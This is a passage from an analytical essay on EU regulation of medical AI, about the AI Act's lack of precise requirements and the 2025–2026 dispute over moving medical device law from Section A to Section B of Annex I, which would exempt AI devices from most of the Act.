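Figures from environmental and industrial safety regulation are encouraging but, like the Salmonella data, they don't show that the rules caused the improvement. Massachusetts required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans, and their use of these chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999. The state claimed some of the credit, but toxic emissions also fell faster than average in many other New England states, which had no comparable programme. In the American chemical industry, damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first federal rule requiring companies to plan for accidents dates only from 1992.

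Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that process duties can help but are probably too unreliable to be the main means of environmental protection. This counts against the word "only" in the argument's conclusion, but it doesn't show that prescriptive rules would do better, particularly where firms differ as much as they do in medical AI.

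### Other explanations for the missing steps

Even if the argument for leaving the steps out is sound, lawmakers may have had a different reason for doing so. Political compromise is another obvious explanation, because people who disagree about a number can often agree on the word "appropriate". The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", and the negotiators added "to the best extent possible". That softened the requirement but didn't remove an engineering step. The proposal also already asked for "an appropriate level of accuracy" before the Parliament and the Council had negotiated anything. Bargaining can also make rules more precise, since the Act's detailed paragraphs on face recognition came out of one of its fiercest disputes.

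Lawmakers may also have lacked agreed ways to measure what they wanted. Article 15(2) suggests this, since it requires the Commission to encourage work on such methods. This explanation is strong for explainability, where different tests of the same heat map can disagree, but weak for the missing confidence interval, which statisticians have known how to calculate for decades.

Another possible motive is fear of blame for setting a wrong requirement. If the law set a minimum sensitivity of 90% and a patient died because the software missed a collapsed lung, critics would ask who had chosen 90%. Lawsuits would be a smaller concern, as courts seldom hold legislatures liable for the content of a law. A legally required design could protect the manufacturer, because EU product liability law excuses a manufacturer if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. A minimum sensitivity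 would rarely do so, since the manufacturer remains free to exceed it.

The Act specifies how long to keep records but not what error rates are acceptable. Fear of blame would explain this, but so would the fact that a retention period is easier to choose. The table lists evidence that could distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The five-premise argument | Narrow texts contain precise steps and only broad texts lack them |
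| Political compromise | Early drafts contain steps that negotiators later removed |
| No agreed measurement methods | Minimum results follow soon after experts agree on a method |
| Fear of blame | Internal papers show officials rejecting a workable minimum because they would have to answer for it |

The evidence for the five-premise argument is mixed. The EU's minimum for HIV tests fits it, but the American rule for triage software does not, because it sets no minimum sensitivity even though it covers one narrow type of device. The explanation based on measurement methods can be tested when the European standard on evaluating computer vision is ready, because the Commission will then have an agreed way to measure how well software reads images. If the Commission still sets no minimum for any medical use, the lack of a method will no longer explain why.

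## The dispute over governing medical AI by the AI Act or by device law

The AI Act contains few engineering steps partly because it covers every sector, so one remedy would be to take medical AI out of the Act and rely on device law. The European Commission proposed something close to this in December 2025, and a year later the EU institutions still hadn't settled the matter. The proposal would make only a small change to the Act's text, moving the MDR and the IVDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B.

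### What Section B would mean for the X-ray team

The chest X-ray software would still be high-risk, because Article 6(1) classifies products in both sections the same way. But Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from nearly everything else in the Act, including the duties that would otherwise apply to the company from August 2028. The main provisions left are Articles 102 to 109, which amend the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and other Section B products to require the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Until it does so, the high-risk label has little practical effect.

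The table compares the two sections on the assumption that the Commission hasn't yet written any AI rules under device law.

| Question | MDR in Section A | MDR in Section B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the software high-risk? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a notified body check it before sale? | Yes, under both laws | Yes, under the MDR |
| Must the team set its accuracy targets before testing? | Yes, under Article 9 | Partly, since the clinical evaluation plan must name parameters for judging benefit and risk |
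| Must it examine its training data for bias? | Yes, under Article 10 | No explicit duty |
| Must the software log events automatically? | Yes, under Article 12 | No explicit duty |
| Can the notified body demand the training data? | Yes, where relevant | It can ask for further evidence, but the MDR doesn't mention training data |
| Must the hospital assign competent people to oversee the software? | Yes, under Article 26 | No such duty in EU device law |

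A company that had already built its event log would be unlikely to remove it. The difference would matter more at a company behind schedule, where a manager asks which of the remaining tasks the law requires.

It is also unclear whether the company would keep its permission under Article 4a to use sensitive data to check for bias if almost all of the Act stopped applying to the product.

### Two proposals, a vote and a compromise

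The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, COM(2025) 836, published on 19 November 2025, left medical devices in Section A and built on that arrangement. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) prints the Commission's text next to Parliament's changes. In the Commission's version, an organisation that wanted to assess devices under both the MDR and the AI Act could have made a single application and undergone a single assessment.

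Less than four weeks later, on 16 December, the Commission proposed moving the MDR and the IVDR to Section B. The clause was a small part of a large reform of device law, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), or COM(2025) 1023, and AI was not the reform's main concern. According to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, an evaluation had found that the existing device rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. Some manufacturers had withdrawn critical devices from the European market, and the Commission wanted to stop such shortages.

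The two proposals then went through Parliament separately. The committees on the internal market and on civil liberties handled the AI omnibus, while the public health committee (SANT) took charge of the device reform.

On 26 March 2026, Parliament went further than either proposal and voted to move every product law in Section A to Section B. It also deleted the Commission's passages on the single application, which would have been pointless with Section A empty. The Council, which represents the member states, did not accept the full change, and on 7 May negotiators agreed to move only machinery. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) attributed that exemption to "sustained pressure from Germany". If so, negotiators may have treated machinery differently from medical devices more for political reasons than because of any finding about how well each product law deals with AI.

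*Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a note on the agreement by the law firm Taylor Wessing, called the question of whether the high-risk rules cover AI devices "now settled". That was correct for the omnibus, which became Regulation 2026/1744 in July. But the device reform was still under negotiation and contained the clause that would reopen the question.

Instead of a wholesale move, the omnibus gives the Commission a narrower power to limit individual duties that a product law already covers. Under recital 5 of the EU regulation, the Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule that it writes itself and that Parliament and the Council can block but not amend. The Commission must name the products and duties concerned and must not lower the overall level of protection.

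For example, the Commission might find that the MDR's rules on risk management protect patients' health as well as Article 9 does, but don't protect fundamental rights comparably. It could then apply only the part of Article 9 on fundamental rights to devices. The X-ray company would duplicate less documentation, but would still have to consider whether its software discriminates.

In Section A, a duty applies until the Commission limits it, so the company is left with duplicate paperwork if the Commission does nothing. In Section B, a duty applies only once the Commission writes it into device law, and until then patients go without the additional protection.

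### Where the device reform stands in December 2026

The clearest official account of the member states' views is the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report of 5 June. Several delegations supported the Commission's plan to create "one regulatory framework" for AI devices by limiting how far the AI Act applies to them. Some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers so that device law would have its own specific AI requirements. The report doesn't name the countries.

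SANT adopted its position on 3 December, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes it as largely keeping the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, responded on the day of the vote by warning about exemptions from the AI Act.

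The Council followed on 8 December with its general approach, its position for negotiations with Parliament. TÜV-Verband welcomed progress on the reform in *Medizinprodukte*, published the same day, but criticised weaker safety requirements for AI. Pharma Deutschland also commented on the general approach that day in *MDR-Reform*, objecting instead that manufacturers would still have to renew their certificates.

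Both institutions therefore seem willing to reduce how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. The TÜV association's wording could describe either a full move to Section B or a narrower exemption, and it comes from a critic. The difference matters to the X-ray company because Article 10 could still apply under a narrower exemption.

Neither position is law. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that a vote by the whole Parliament was expected in December, earlier than the Council's report had suggested in June. Parliament and the Council then have to agree on one text. The AI omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, but lawmakers urgently needed it to postpone a deadline. The Council took almost a year just to reach a position on the device reform.

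The AI Act's duties for devices begin in less than 20 months. If the reform takes effect first and includes the full move, those duties may never apply to the X-ray company. If it takes effect later, the company could have to comply for a few months before the duties are lifted. A team collecting images now has to plan before it knows the outcome. It will probably keep the results for each patient group either way, since US rules for triage software require much of that work.

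### What the parties want

MedTech Europe wants a "single, sector-specific compliance pathway". It lobbied Commission President Ursula von der Leyen jointly with COCIR, which represents makers of medical imaging equipment, and DIGITALEUROPE, which represents digital technology companies. Under its plan, the requirements for high-risk AI would apply to devices through the MDR and the IVDR, and the notified bodies that already assess devices would check compliance.

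The AI Act already allows a company to combine its documents and go through one assessment, so the saving would be smaller than the phrase "parallel obligations" suggests. But the X-ray company still has to work with two sets of definitions and two sets of standards, and a notified body still needs two designations. Two authorities could also disagree about the same product, and the legislature warned in the omnibus against such "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

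The association says it wants to keep the AI safeguards. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe welcomed Parliament's vote in March because, on its reading, human oversight, data governance and logging would "remain intact" and only the route for checking them would change. It also acknowledged "a real risk" that simplification could remove AI-specific duties. In June, it again asked for the AI requirements to appear in device law. A move to Section B without such requirements would be cheaper for the association's members but would not deliver what it says it wants.

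Health Action International, an Amsterdam-based non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, objects that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the duties attached to it. Article 2(2) supports this objection as long as device law has no AI rules of its own. The loss would extend beyond manufacturers' duties to those of hospitals under Article 26, such as assigning competent people to oversee the software. The rules for cars and aircraft require the Commission to take account of Articles 8 to 15 only. If the device reform copied that model, the Commission would have no instruction to replace the hospitals' duties.

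The TÜV association (TÜV-Verband) objects both to removing medical devices from the AI Act and to doing so through the reform of device law. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), published as the EU's health ministers met on 30 September, it warned of this "Sektor-Exit" (sector exit) and asked how anyone could call for AI tests while deleting the AI rules.

The association also worries about a second part of the reform, which would reduce the involvement of notified bodies for some devices. Diagnostic software that no longer needed an outside check would drop out of the high-risk class even if the MDR stayed in Section A.

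TÜV companies earn money from testing and certifying products, so they have an interest in more checks, while MedTech Europe's members pay for those checks and have the opposite interest. After a move to Section B, the TÜV companies would still assess the X-ray software under the MDR and would lose only the AI part of the work. In December, the TÜV association also proposed less testing and lower costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, which would reduce its members' income from those manufacturers.

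The member states that favour a single framework have a good argument if device law receives AI requirements. A text written only for devices could deal with chest drains or the labelling of scans. But several delegations also objected to new powers that would let the Commission change definitions and requirements through delegated acts. The Council's report doesn't show whether these were the same delegations. If they were, they want the Commission to add AI requirements to device law but distrust the delegated acts it would use to do so.

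### Whether device law already covers bias, logging and oversight

The case for a simple move is strongest if the MDR already contains the AI Act's duties in other words, and it largely does for risk management, documentation and quality management.

Its coverage of bias is patchier. The MDR's annex on clinical investigations requires the study plan to include measures to minimise bias and to explain how well the participants represent the target population. Article 10 has a similar requirement for test data. But the annex applies to formal investigations on patients, and the X-ray company will probably test its software on stored images. The annex also covers the study and not the training data, so a team could follow it fully without checking how many training images show a chest drain.

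The MDR requires manufacturers to make devices traceable through unique identifiers and to monitor them after sale. Neither duty requires the software to record a score for each image. On oversight, the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error and to consider users' training and working conditions. A notified body could read this as covering a radiologist who relies too much on the flags, although the MDR does not mention automation bias. The MDR has no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to consider risks to fundamental rights.

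This comparison covers only the text of the laws. Notified bodies may already ask about training data, since the MDR requires software to follow the state of the art. The best evidence would be a sample of their assessment reports for AI devices, showing how often they asked about bias and what they did with the answers, but those reports are mostly confidential.

The power in recital 5 could produce some of this evidence, because the Commission can limit a duty only after establishing that device law gives protection equivalent to that duty. A move to Section B requires no such comparison. The Commission also didn't prepare an impact assessment for the device reform. According to the Council's progress report, the Commission considered one unnecessary because the key features of existing law would stay the same. A defender of the move could argue that removing the AI duties takes nothing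 away from patients today because the duties haven't started yet, but that argument doesn't cover patients in 2029.

### Whether the new rules would arrive in time

If the Commission uses its power under recital 5 by the deadline of 2 August 2027, companies will have a year to adjust before the duties begin. If the Commission misses the deadline, companies will have to comply with both laws in full, which would be expensive but wouldn't leave a gap in protection.

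The Section B route takes more steps. The legislature has to pass the reform before the Commission can adopt AI rules under it, and Parliament and the Council would then need time to consider any delegated acts. The Commission has been slow to adopt specifications under device law. The MDR originally required it to adopt common specifications by May 2020 for products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and lasers for hair removal. The legislature extended the deadline by a year, but the Commission didn't adopt the specifications until December 2022. Its specifications for the highest-risk laboratory tests, including HIV tests, appeared about six weeks after the IVDR had begun to apply.

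Aviation offers a slightly better precedent, because aircraft have been in Section B from the start. The EU's aviation safety agency published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, 15 months after the AI Act entered into force. However, that agency has engineers whose job is to write technical rules, and device regulation has no equivalent. The reform would give the European Medicines Agency a larger supporting role, but the Council's report describes this mainly as coordination and scientific advice.

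The EU has just made the same move for machinery, which may provide a more direct test of the TÜV association's warning. If sectoral AI rules for machines are in place by 2028, the warning will look less urgent. The legislature could also avoid most of the risk by delaying the effective date of the move for medical devices until AI rules exist under device law. MedTech Europe would have little basis to object to that, given the reasons it has stated publicly.

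### Whether a device text would be more specific

Supporters of device law can point to the EU's minimum results for HIV tests, which the Commission set under the IVDR.

But device law doesn't automatically set such numbers. The MDR, for example, requires "sufficient accuracy". The Commission could write better rules after a move to Section B, but the easiest option would be to copy Articles 8 to 15 into a delegated act with a few words changed. The X-ray team would then have one framework instead of two, but would still have to work out what "sufficiently representative" means. The delegations that asked for specific sectoral requirements may have seen this risk.

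The Commission could also set specific requirements for medical AI without moving the MDR to another section. Article 9 of the MDR lets it adopt common specifications for devices where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, or where it has to address a public health concern. It could set a minimum sensitivity for pneumothorax software, name the patient groups for which a company must report results separately, or specify how many radiologists must label each test image. It does not appear to have done any of this for AI that reads medical images, although the MDR has applied since May 2021.
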